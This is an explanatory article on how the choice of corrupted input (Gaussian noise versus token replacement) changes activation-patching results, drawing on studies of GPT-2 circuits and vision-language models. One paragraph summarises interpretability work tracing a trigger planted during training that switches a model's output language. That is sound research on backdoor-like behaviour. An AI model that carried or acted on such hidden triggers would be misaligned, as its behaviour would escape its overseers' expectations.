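# How the Choice of Corrupted or Counterfactual Inputs Changes Activation Patching Conclusions

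## How activation patching works and where the second input enters

Activation patching is used to find which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores the numbers that one part computes, then runs it on a second input and replaces that part's numbers with the stored ones. If the output changes substantially, the researcher concludes that the part matters to the behaviour. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain trained networks by their internal computations. Other names for it and its close variants include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

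Much of the published work on activation patching studies language models. The first input is usually easy to choose, since it is a prompt on which the model shows the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. The second is harder, because that behaviour does not determine whether to add random noise to one word of the prompt, swap one name for another, or replace every name. Zhang and Nanda (2023) observed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that papers tended to construct the second input in different ways, and their experiments showed that this choice can change which parts of a model appear important.

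### The parts that a patch can reach

A transformer language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a numbered position. For each position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream (768 numbers in GPT-2 small, the model in most of the examples below). The list initially encodes the token and its position, and each layer reads from it and adds to it.

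Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted blend of their information to the current position's stream. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. An MLP layer transforms the information already in the stream at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Together, the logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

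GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer. An activation is the set of numbers a component produces on a particular input. Researchers can patch the whole residual stream at one layer and position, the output of an MLP layer, the output of one head, or a single neuron.

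### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda explain the procedure with prompts about two landmarks. The clean input is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris", and the corrupted input is "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome".

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores the activations of all the components under study.
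2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher records its output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but when the computation reaches one chosen component, say an attention head, the researcher replaces its activation with the one from the Eiffel Tower prompt. Everything after that point runs as usual on the altered numbers.

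If the model now answers "Paris", the activation of that one head was enough to transfer the answer. Repeating this for every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, since otherwise an activation from the fifth position of one could be patched onto a word with a different function in the other.

To turn the change in output into a number, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. Here that is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". They then scale it by the distance between the two unpatched runs:

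$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patched run did no better than the corrupted run, and a score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean behaviour. A component that works against the right answer can score below 0.

In the *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for the TransformerLens interpretability library, GPT-2 small receives the prompt "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The logit difference, measured as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", is 3.34. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the preference, and the difference becomes −3.20. With the first prompt as the clean input and the second as the corrupted one, the denominator is the clean difference minus the corrupted difference, or 3.34 + 3.20 = 6.54. If patching a certain head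 raised the logit difference from −3.20 to 1.70 (an invented figure), the head's score would be (1.70 + 3.20) / 6.54, or 0.75.

A patch can raise this score without carrying over any information about Mary. If it merely disrupts the model so that "John" and "Mary" get equal logits, the logit difference is 0 and the score is 3.20 / 6.54, or 0.49. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of such false positives and advise researchers to check the two logits separately. The problem is worst when the corrupted input makes the model confident in the wrong answer, because removing that confidence then raises the score more.

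The procedure so far puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. Noising does the reverse: the researcher stores activations from the corrupted run, puts one of them into the clean run, and checks for damage to the clean answer. Noising does not require random noise and is distinct from Gaussian noise corruption, which creates the corrupted input by adding random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens. Denoising tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether the behaviour needs it, and the two can give different results for the same component.

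### Only the difference travels

Researchers can also study a component without a second input by setting its output to zero, which is called ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching in most situations because an activation holds many kinds of information at once. On "The Colosseum is in", the activations encode that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the sentence states a location. Zeroing an activation disturbs all of these. With patching, researchers can keep nearly the same clean prompt and change the second prompt to answer different questions. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where the model stores the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark. Using the pair "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the country of" finds the parts that select which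 fact about the landmark to retrieve.

The selectivity comes from a simple identity. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, treats a patch as an addition:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{corrupted}} + (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

The patch changes the corrupted run only through the bracketed difference. If a component computes the same activations on both inputs, this difference is zero, the patched run is identical to the corrupted run, and the component scores zero, even if deleting it would ruin the answer.

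Nanda uses the identity to estimate patching results cheaply. For a small change, the effect of a patch on the logit difference is roughly

$$\Delta LD \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial LD}{\partial a}$$

where the gradient on the right measures how sensitive the output is to that activation. He found the estimate decent for the outputs of single heads and bad for whole residual streams, so it is a guide and no more than that. But it does separate two things that a patching score runs together. A component can score low because the output is insensitive to it, or because the two inputs hardly differ as far as that component is concerned. The second input has a hand in the sensitivity as well, since in denoising the gradient belongs to the corrupted run, where every component that the researcher leaves alone is in its corrupted state.

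Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the point with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that respond differently to Merkel and to Biden. It cannot reveal a component that only detects that the sentence is about a political leader, or one that only detects that the answer should be a country, because both prompts share these features. Finding those components would require a corrupted input that is not about a leader or does not call for a country. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this selectivity the method's great advantage, and it is an advantage for studying how the model gets from a particular person to a particular country. But it is easy to forget when reading a plot of patching scores, where a component that does the same thing on both prompts looks the same as one that does nothing.

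In a real model, a head that responds to political leaders would be unlikely to produce identical numbers on the two prompts, so its score would be small but not exactly zero. Exact zeros do occur, though. Nanda patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small at every layer and position, with "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" as the clean input and the same sentence with "Mary gave the bag" as the corrupted one. The prompts are identical up to the changed name, and attention in GPT-2 runs only backwards, so the activations before that name are identical too and patching them has no effect. Nanda remarks that these tokens "obviously don't matter". This is true of the difference between the two prompts, which he was tracing, but the behaviour does depend on these tokens, because one of them is the "Mary" that the model copies to produce its answer.

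The patches that had an effect were at the changed name in the early layers and at the last token in the late layers, with a fairly sharp switch at layers 7 and 8. They trace how one piece of information, which of the two people is giving the bag, moves through the network. As Nanda points out, they don't show how the model recognises that the sentence is of this type or that a name should come next.

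Changing the metric does not solve this problem. Zhang and Nanda consider a head that raises the logits of all names equally. If the corruption leaves the head's activation unchanged, patching the head has no effect on any metric. If the corruption does change the activation, patching still does not affect the logit difference, because the head adds the same amount to the logits of the right and wrong names. They regard the second result as desirable, since such a head does not help choose between the names.

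### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The John and Mary prompts belong to a task called indirect object identification (IOI), and much of the evidence about corrupted inputs comes from this task. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the next word should be "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). The subject's name occurs twice, first as S1 and then as S2.

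*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) investigates how GPT-2 small solves this task. Its prompts come from 15 sentence templates, filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with common places and objects, all one token long. The two names in the opening clause appear in either order. Across 100,000 such prompts, the mean logit difference was 3.56. The model ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time and gave the indirect object an average probability of 49%. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small reaches a lower accuracy of 79.7% on the task, presumably because the right name has to beat every other token there, not only the subject's name.

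Wang and colleagues explain the behaviour with a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries it out. The circuit contains 26 attention heads, which together find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

The circuit first detects the repeated name at S2. Duplicate token heads there attend back to S1, signaling that the name has occurred before and where. Induction heads at S2 get the same information indirectly. Previous token heads copy the identity of S1 onto the token just after it, and the induction heads attend to that token.

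S-inhibition heads act at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. They attend to S2, take up the signal about the repeated name, and pass it to the name mover heads, which also act at the last token. This turns the name movers away from both occurrences of "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" (with an average weight of 0.59). They then copy whatever name they attend to into the output. Wang and colleagues tested the S-inhibition heads by noising, replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences in which the two people had exchanged roles. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, meaning the model now favored the subject's name about as strongly as it had favored the correct one.

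Negative name mover heads attend to names as the name movers do, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging protects the model from large losses when it is wrong. Backup name mover heads contribute little until the name movers are disrupted. Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over the copying.

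| Class of head | Heads | Position at which they act | Position to which they mainly attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | S1 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | the token after S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | IO |
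| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | mixed: IO for four of them, S1 or S2 as well or instead for the rest |

Three of these heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have blurred attention patterns and fit their class only loosely. With every other head knocked out, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, which is good. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, they found sets that opened a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. They also left the MLP layers intact, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are missing. The list is therefore a useful but incomplete map of the attention heads, which matters whenever someone grades a patching method by how many of these heads it recovers.

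### The three-random-names corruption

Wang and colleagues also needed a second input, to trace the circuit and to knock out heads. They generated it from the same templates but filled the three name slots with unrelated random names, and called the resulting distribution pABC. In Zhang and Nanda's example, "John and Mary [...], John" becomes "Alice and Bob [...], Carol". No name repeats, so the sentence has no single plausible indirect object, but it is still grammatical.

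They made this choice because of the same zero-difference point. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average over many reference sentences, which removes whatever varies among those sentences and keeps whatever is constant. One name occurs twice in every IOI sentence, so an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the duplicate signal, which averaging over pABC removes.

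Wang and colleagues took each pABC average within a single template to hold grammatical information constant. A head that only detects that somebody is giving something to somebody, or that a name should come next, therefore behaves the same on the two distributions, and no experiment with pABC could have put it on the list of 26 heads.

The second input can also determine whether a metric works. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small with pABC as the corruption and measured the probability of the original indirect object instead of the logit difference. That probability was already only 0.0005 in the corrupted run. Because a probability cannot fall below zero, the negative name movers could barely lower it further, and the experiment detected neither of them. The logit difference still detected both on the same runs.

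A rule for producing corrupted inputs from clean ones, such as "replace all three names at random", defines a counterfactual family. The list of 26 heads in the IOI circuit comes largely from this family, so a head that scores high under another family is not necessarily a false detection just because it is missing from the list.

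## Gaussian noise compared with replaced tokens

Zhang and Nanda compared two prominent ways of corrupting inputs, Gaussian noise and symmetric token replacement. They ran both on five tasks, using the same model and clean prompts, and checked whether the same components came out as important. The important components often differed, although in some tasks the two methods agreed more than the paper's summary suggests.

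### The two procedures

Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. To apply Gaussian noise corruption, a researcher picks the tokens that carry the key information, such as the name of a landmark, and adds a random number to every entry of their embeddings:

$$\tilde{e} = e + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, (3\sigma)^2)$$

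Here σ is the standard deviation of the token embeddings, estimated from a body of text. The model processes the altered embeddings as usual, although no real word has such an embedding. If the entries of ordinary embeddings vary by about σ, noise with a standard deviation of 3σ contributes nine times as much variance as the word, so only about a tenth of the variance in the model's input comes from the word.

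Symmetric token replacement replaces the key tokens with related ones of equal length, such as "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda chose replacements so that the corrupted prompt could equally well serve as a clean one. Adding noise doesn't provide a specific wrong answer for calculating the logit difference, so to keep the comparison fair, they used the wrong answer from the replacement pair in the noise experiments too.

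### Causal tracing and the middle-layer peak

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the noise method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and called it causal tracing. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They collected 1,000 factual prompts that the model completes correctly and added noise to the subject of each, using ten noise samples per prompt. This lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. They then restored clean activations one place at a time and measured how much of the probability recovered.

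Two places stood out, the last token of the prompt in the late layers and the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising because the model's prediction comes from there. At the subject's last token, restoring the residual stream at layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Those two figures come from restoring ten adjacent layers together, because restoring a single MLP or attention output had a negligible effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also based a method for editing facts on this conclusion.

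Meng and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the form of the corruption. When they also added noise to the token after the subject, the results stayed substantially the same. Replacing the 3σ noise with noise matched to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, or with uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ, gave smaller effects that were still large enough to trace. Noise of one standard deviation barely affected the answer, so there was little for a patch to restore. That fits the arithmetic above, since at that level about half of the variance still comes from the word.

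These checks support the claim that the result does not depend on one recipe for noise. But they all disturb the embeddings at random, so they could not show how replacing the subject with another would affect the peak.

### The peak under replacement

To test this, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of prompts from those used by Meng and colleagues. The two prompts in a pair had the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). Each prompt served once as the clean input and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts. Zhang and Nanda then restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time.

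With Gaussian noise, the patching effect peaked clearly around layer 16, close to the peak Meng and colleagues had found. With replaced tokens, Zhang and Nanda saw barely any peak, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise as with replaced tokens. They found a similar gap in the smaller GPT-2 large.

The number of layers patched together also matters. When Zhang and Nanda restored one MLP layer at a time, the middle layers showed a weak peak or none under either corruption. With Gaussian noise and probability as the metric, as in the original study, restoring several layers jointly gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the separate effects. The sharp middle-layer peak therefore depends on both the noise and the joint restoration, and it is much weaker evidence about any single layer than it appears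 from the plots.

The other half of the original claim, that the last subject token is the important one, holds up better. Zhang and Nanda summed the patching effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the subject's middle tokens. With probability as the metric, the ratio was 1.74 under noise and 4.33 under replacement. With logit difference, it was 0.77 under noise, which means the middle tokens mattered more, and 1.22 under replacement. Replacement flattens the profile across layers but favours the last subject token more strongly than noise does, so noise is not the more sensitive method in every respect.

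### The same heads, or different ones

For indirect object identification, Zhang and Nanda corrupted only S2, the second "John" in "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding. They patched the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. They did this separately for logit difference, probability, and KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution is from the clean run's.

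| Metric | Heads that both corruptions detect | Replacement only | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | none | 3.0 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10, 3.0, 11.10 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7, 11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10 |

All of these heads belong to the 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues. The two methods detect different sets under every metric, as Zhang and Nanda stress, but with logit difference, the metric they recommend, the sets differ by one head out of eight. Both corruptions also miss most of the circuit, including two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 10.0. That changes when the researcher corrupts S1 and the indirect object instead, so the choice of tokens to corrupt can matter more here than the choice between noise and replacement.

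With logit difference as the metric, only noise detects head 3.0, a duplicate token head. Zhang and Nanda do not explain the discrepancy, but the zero-difference rule suggests a reason. The replaced prompt still contains a repeated name, "Mary", so a head that mainly registers repetition does much the same thing on both prompts and scores low. Noise removes the repetition, so the head's activation changes more. With probability as the metric, only noise detects head 11.10, a negative name mover. The floor on probability explains this, because the right name keeps an average probability of 0.13 under noise but only 0.03 under replacement, which leaves less room for a decrease.

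Head 0.10 is also a duplicate token head and should help with the task, but its patching score under noise is negative, which would suggest that it hurts performance. Zhang and Nanda found that its attention from S2 to S1 largely disappears when S2 is noisy. They suspect that the noise disrupts the head because it is in the first layer and reads the noised embedding directly.

The second circuit task was greater-than, in which a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" calls for a two-digit number above 45. Hanna and colleagues had already studied how GPT-2 small does this. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt either by changing the 45 to 01, which keeps the sentence natural but removes almost all of the constraint, or by adding Gaussian noise to the embedding of the 45. They write that the two methods find mostly different sets of heads, with little overlap except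 7.10 and 9.1.

Their table of results shows more overlap than that. With logit difference, replacement and noise each find five heads that help. Replacement finds 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 and 10.4, and noise shares 7.10, 9.1 and 10.4. With KL divergence, the methods share 6.9, 7.10 and 9.1, which is three of the four heads that replacement finds. With probability, they share only 7.10 and 9.1. Earlier studies with more elaborate methods identified 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1, and noise finds all of these except 8.11 under at least one of the three metrics.

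The noise results are messy. With KL divergence, noise marks four additional heads as helpful that replacement never detects. With noise, head 6.1 also appears harmful under logit difference but helpful under the other two metrics. The noise results do include real heads, but someone with only those results would have no good way to tell them from the rest.

A third task, completing Python documentation, shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The model, which has four attention layers and no MLP layers, must predict which of a function's arguments comes next in the function's description. With probability as the metric, noise and replacement detect the same two heads at the last token, 3.0 and 3.6, which an earlier analysis of this model had found directly responsible for copying the argument's name. With logit difference, both methods still detect these heads, but noise also detects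 several others, including four with negative effects. Zhang and Nanda find that 3.0 and 3.6 usually have the largest effects whatever the method, so the choice of corruption here mostly changes which weaker heads are detected.

### Arithmetic, where replacement gives the sharper peak

Noise does not always produce sharper peaks than token replacement, so scaling its peaks down would not be a reliable correction. In their arithmetic experiments, Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, two solved sums followed by an unsolved one. They corrupted the two numbers in the unsolved sum, either with noise or by replacing them with other random numbers from the same range, and patched one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise, by a factor of up to 4. For multiplication, the two methods gave similar results.

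The setup differs from the factual-recall one in the model, the position, and the use of single layers instead of windows, so the reversal has no obvious single cause. Zhang and Nanda call the sensitivity to the corruption "rather unpredictable". Researchers therefore can't correct an old noise result by dividing its peak by a constant, and have to rerun the experiment with replaced tokens.

The same task shows how a corruption can inflate a metric. Stolfo and colleagues, whose arithmetic study Zhang and Nanda were following, divided patching effects by the probability of the original answer in the corrupted run. Replacing the numbers makes that probability tiny, because the model now confidently solves a different problem, so the division turns modest differences between layers into an extremely pronounced peak. Noise usually leaves the original answer with a non-negligible probability,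 so the inflation is much smaller.

### Whether noise breaks the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspect that the methods disagree partly because noise is off-distribution: it puts the model into states that never arose in training. How components behave in those states may be a poor guide to how they behave on real text. To test this, Zhang and Nanda examined the name movers in GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name to the output.

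On clean prompts, the name movers give the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58. Under replacement they keep this pattern with the two names' roles swapped, as expected, since the sentence is still an ordinary one. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on S1. Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the name movers' internal mechanism as well as removing the information they need.

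But an intact circuit could also produce this split. The name movers normally attend less to the name that occurs twice. Once noise has erased the second "John", the sentence contains one John and one Mary, so an intact circuit should attend to both roughly equally. To separate the two explanations, one could put a third real name at S2, which also removes the repetition but keeps the sentence natural, and check whether the name movers still split their attention.

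In a second experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean activations of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers' attention away from the wrong name. This recovered the whole behaviour when tokens had been replaced, with a normalised logit difference of 1.04, but the difference reached only 0.49 when noise had been added. The name movers' attention also returned almost to its clean pattern under replacement, but not under noise.

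The missing repetition does not easily explain this, because the restored heads supply the signal that the repetition would have produced. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise also sends the name movers other corrupted information, which the restored heads cannot cancel. Attention runs only backwards, so noise at S2 does not affect the earlier positions of "John" and "Mary". The corrupted information must therefore reach the name movers from S2 and the tokens after it, through components outside the S-inhibition class. Under noise, those components process an embedding that belongs to no word, instead of the real name they receive under token replacement.

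This is decent evidence for the off-distribution objection, but it comes from one circuit in one small model, and Zhang and Nanda call it tentative. They say noise could conceivably lead to unreliable or illusory results, but they decline to call the noise results illusory or overly inflated, noting that noise gives the flatter profile on arithmetic. They recommend using replaced tokens whenever possible.

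### What noise still offers

Some prompts have no good replacement. The subject may have an unusual number of tokens, or there may be nothing analogous to swap in. Zhang and Nanda accept Gaussian noise in those cases. Noise requires no second prompt, and researchers can apply it automatically to thousands of sentences, as Meng and colleagues did.

Noise also disturbs more properties of the input than token replacement does. When the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower, a component that responds only to what the two have in common scores close to zero. Noise on the landmark's name removes both which landmark it is and the fact that it is a landmark, so the same component can score higher. Head 3.0 may be an example. However, the researcher cannot tell which of the many lost properties a high score reflects, and some high scores may reflect only the model's reaction to a strange input.

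Another weakness of Gaussian noise is that its success depends heavily on the noise level. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that at levels slightly below the one Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer despite the corruption. They attribute this finding to Zhang and Nanda, but that paper describes noise only at three standard deviations. Meng and colleagues found that their effects nearly vanished at one standard deviation, which is consistent with the warning but doesn't show how sharply the effects drop just below three. Too much noise, on the other hand, stops the model from functioning at all. Replacing tokens avoids the choice of noise level, though a researcher still has to choose the replacement word.

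### Patches that leave the natural distribution

Replacing tokens makes the corrupted input an ordinary sentence, so the off-distribution objection no longer applies to the corrupted run. It still applies to the patched run, which combines one activation from the clean prompt with everything around it from the corrupted prompt, because that combination might not occur in a run on any single sentence.

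*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching between two natural inputs can produce a state that no natural input produces. In its simplest example, the activations that a model naturally produces for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius *r* around some centre. One activation lies on the right edge, at (*r*, 0) from the centre, and another on the top edge, at (0, *r*). Patching the first coordinate of the right-hand point into the top one gives (*r*, *r*), which is √2·*r* from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes that avoid this problem are boxes aligned with the coordinate axes. A real network's activations are unlikely to form such a box.

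They then measured the effect in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three other kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to re-express activations as a few active features), and swapping learned subspaces between two inputs. In each case the altered activations lay further from natural activations than those lay from each other, which shows that interventions commonly move activations outside the natural distribution. The measurements did not include a comparison of noise with replaced tokens, so they can't be used to rank the two.

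Whether an unnatural activation does harm depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. Part of the change to an activation may lie in directions that the next layer's weights ignore. If *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh*, so adding *v* doesn't change what that layer computes. Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless for most claims about behaviour, and call a case pernicious when the unnatural activation triggers a computation that natural inputs never use.

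They build a small network by hand, in which an activation of four numbers feeds three hidden units. Each unit outputs zero unless its weighted sum is positive, and the network outputs "class A" if any unit fires. On natural inputs of class A, either unit 1 or unit 2 fires and unit 3 stays silent. On natural inputs of class B, all three are silent. If a researcher takes the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) and adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), the result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 remain silent, but unit 3, with weights (1, 1, −1, −1), receives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and fires. The output changes to class A, as the researcher intended, but through a unit that the network doesn't use to recognise natural class A inputs.

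The example is relevant to patching because the behaviour alone would not reveal the mistake. A high denoising score shows that an activation can restore the answer in a mixed state, but it does not show for certain that the model produces the answer the same way on a normal prompt. In an extended version of the example, the patch looks harmless in one context and produces a wrong answer in another. Grant and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report how far their interventions push activations from the natural distribution and to repeat the interventions in varied contexts. Noise makes the problem worse because it starts from an unnatural run, but using replaced tokens does not remove the problem.

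### Larger models and images

Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used noise patching much recently, but at least two 2026 papers still use it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats causal tracing with noise at three standard deviations on four models. It again finds an early site at the last subject token, carried mainly by MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position, which extends the original result to a different type of language model. This result doesn't show whether the early site would remain as prominent with replaced tokens, which flattened the peak in GPT-2 XL. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds noise at three standard deviations to all the tokens that represent an image, in four families of models that process images and text together.

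Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, applied noise patching to a larger text model, with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had planted a trigger during training, three Latin words (nine tokens) that switch the model's output from English to French. Unlike Meng and colleagues, they replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise of one standard deviation. Patching under this corruption led them to a circuit in which heads in early layers gather the trigger at the last position and the last MLP layer turns the signal into French. That layer alone recovered 62% of the effect. As a control, they shuffled the nine trigger tokens and patched the early heads again, and the effects of all 128 heads were close to zero. This control varies the trigger rather than the corruption, so it does not compare noise with replaced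 tokens. MLP layers 5 to 30 had negative effects of 5% to 20%, which Kulumba and colleagues attribute to the patched run mixing a clean activation with corrupted ones.

In models that also take images, the image itself can be corrupted. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces the image given to Qwen3-VL-4B with random pixel noise, an all-black image or an all-white one, then restores the clean activations at the text positions in all layers. On questions about spatial relations, the model recovered the right answer in 94.9%, 95.1% and 94.7% of cases respectively, and on locating objects the three figures were also within a point of each other. On recognising objects, it recovered 81.9% with pixel noise and 91.7% with either plain image. The overall pattern is the same, but a gap of about ten points is large for a check meant to show that the choice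 of corruption doesn't matter. All three corruptions also remove the image's content without supplying any other, so they are more like the noise checks of Meng and colleagues than like token replacement.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues made the missing comparison in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024). As an image equivalent of token replacement, they used pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The model was asked a question about the picture and had to choose between the two answers. In both BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, patching with these pairs highlighted early and middle MLP layers, whereas adding noise to the image highlighted only the last ones. As a check, they also used an image generator to alter one element of a picture and leave the rest unchanged, and the patching results closely resembled those from the natural pairs.

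Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable and cite Zhang and Nanda as having demonstrated that it gives illusory results, but Zhang and Nanda claimed less than that. Their argument is also partly circular, because they fault noise for missing middle layers that other studies had found important, and one of the studies they cite, by Meng and colleagues, found those layers using noise. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced the middle-layer peak and replacing tokens nearly removed it. The pattern was reversed in the vision-language models, where the middle layers stood out with replaced images but not with noise.

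## Which part of the prompt is changed

A researcher who corrupts a prompt by replacing tokens must also choose which tokens to replace. For indirect object identification, Zhang and Nanda mostly corrupted S2, the second mention of the subject's name. In a further experiment, they left S2 unchanged and corrupted S1 and the indirect object. The model, task and patching procedure stayed the same, but the list of important heads changed far more than it had when they switched from token replacement to noise.

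Replacing S2 with the indirect object turns "John gave a book to" into "Mary gave a book to" and leaves the opening clause alone. Replacing S1 and the indirect object with two unrelated random names gives something like "When Alice and Bob went to the office, John gave a book to". With logit difference as the metric and the same threshold of two standard deviations in both experiments, they detected these heads:

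| Class of head | S2 replaced | S1 and indirect object replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5.5 | none |
| S-inhibition | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | none |
| Name mover | 9.9 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 10.7, 11.10 |

The two lists share three heads out of nine. When S1 and the indirect object were corrupted, noise and replacement gave exactly the same five heads, so the choice of tokens mattered here but the corruption method did not. The metric also affected the results. With probability instead of logit difference, replacement found only head 9.9, and neither kind of corruption revealed the negative name movers.

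### Following each change through the circuit

Zhang and Nanda suggest that the gap arises because replacing S2 traces the value or the position of the indirect object, while replacing the names in the opening clause shows where the model processes those names. Researchers can follow both changes head by head in the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped.

Replacing S2 leaves "John" and "Mary" in the opening clause, but the repeated name is now Mary instead of John. The circuit uses the output of the previous token heads just after S1, before the change, so that output is identical in the two runs. The duplicate token heads detect a repeated name in both runs, and only the position of its first occurrence differs. The output of the S-inhibition heads changes a lot, because they steer the name movers away from John on the clean prompt and away from Mary on the corrupted prompt. Patching in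 the clean output of one S-inhibition head therefore shifts the attention of several name movers back towards "Mary" and raises the logit difference.

The name movers' own outputs also change completely, from copying "Mary" to copying "John", so the zero-difference rule cannot explain why 9.6 and 10.0 go undetected. A likelier reason is that the detection threshold depends on the other heads' effects. Patching one name mover corrects only that head's output, whereas patching an S-inhibition head redirects several name movers. A few such large effects raise the standard deviation, and with it the threshold that every head's effect must exceed.

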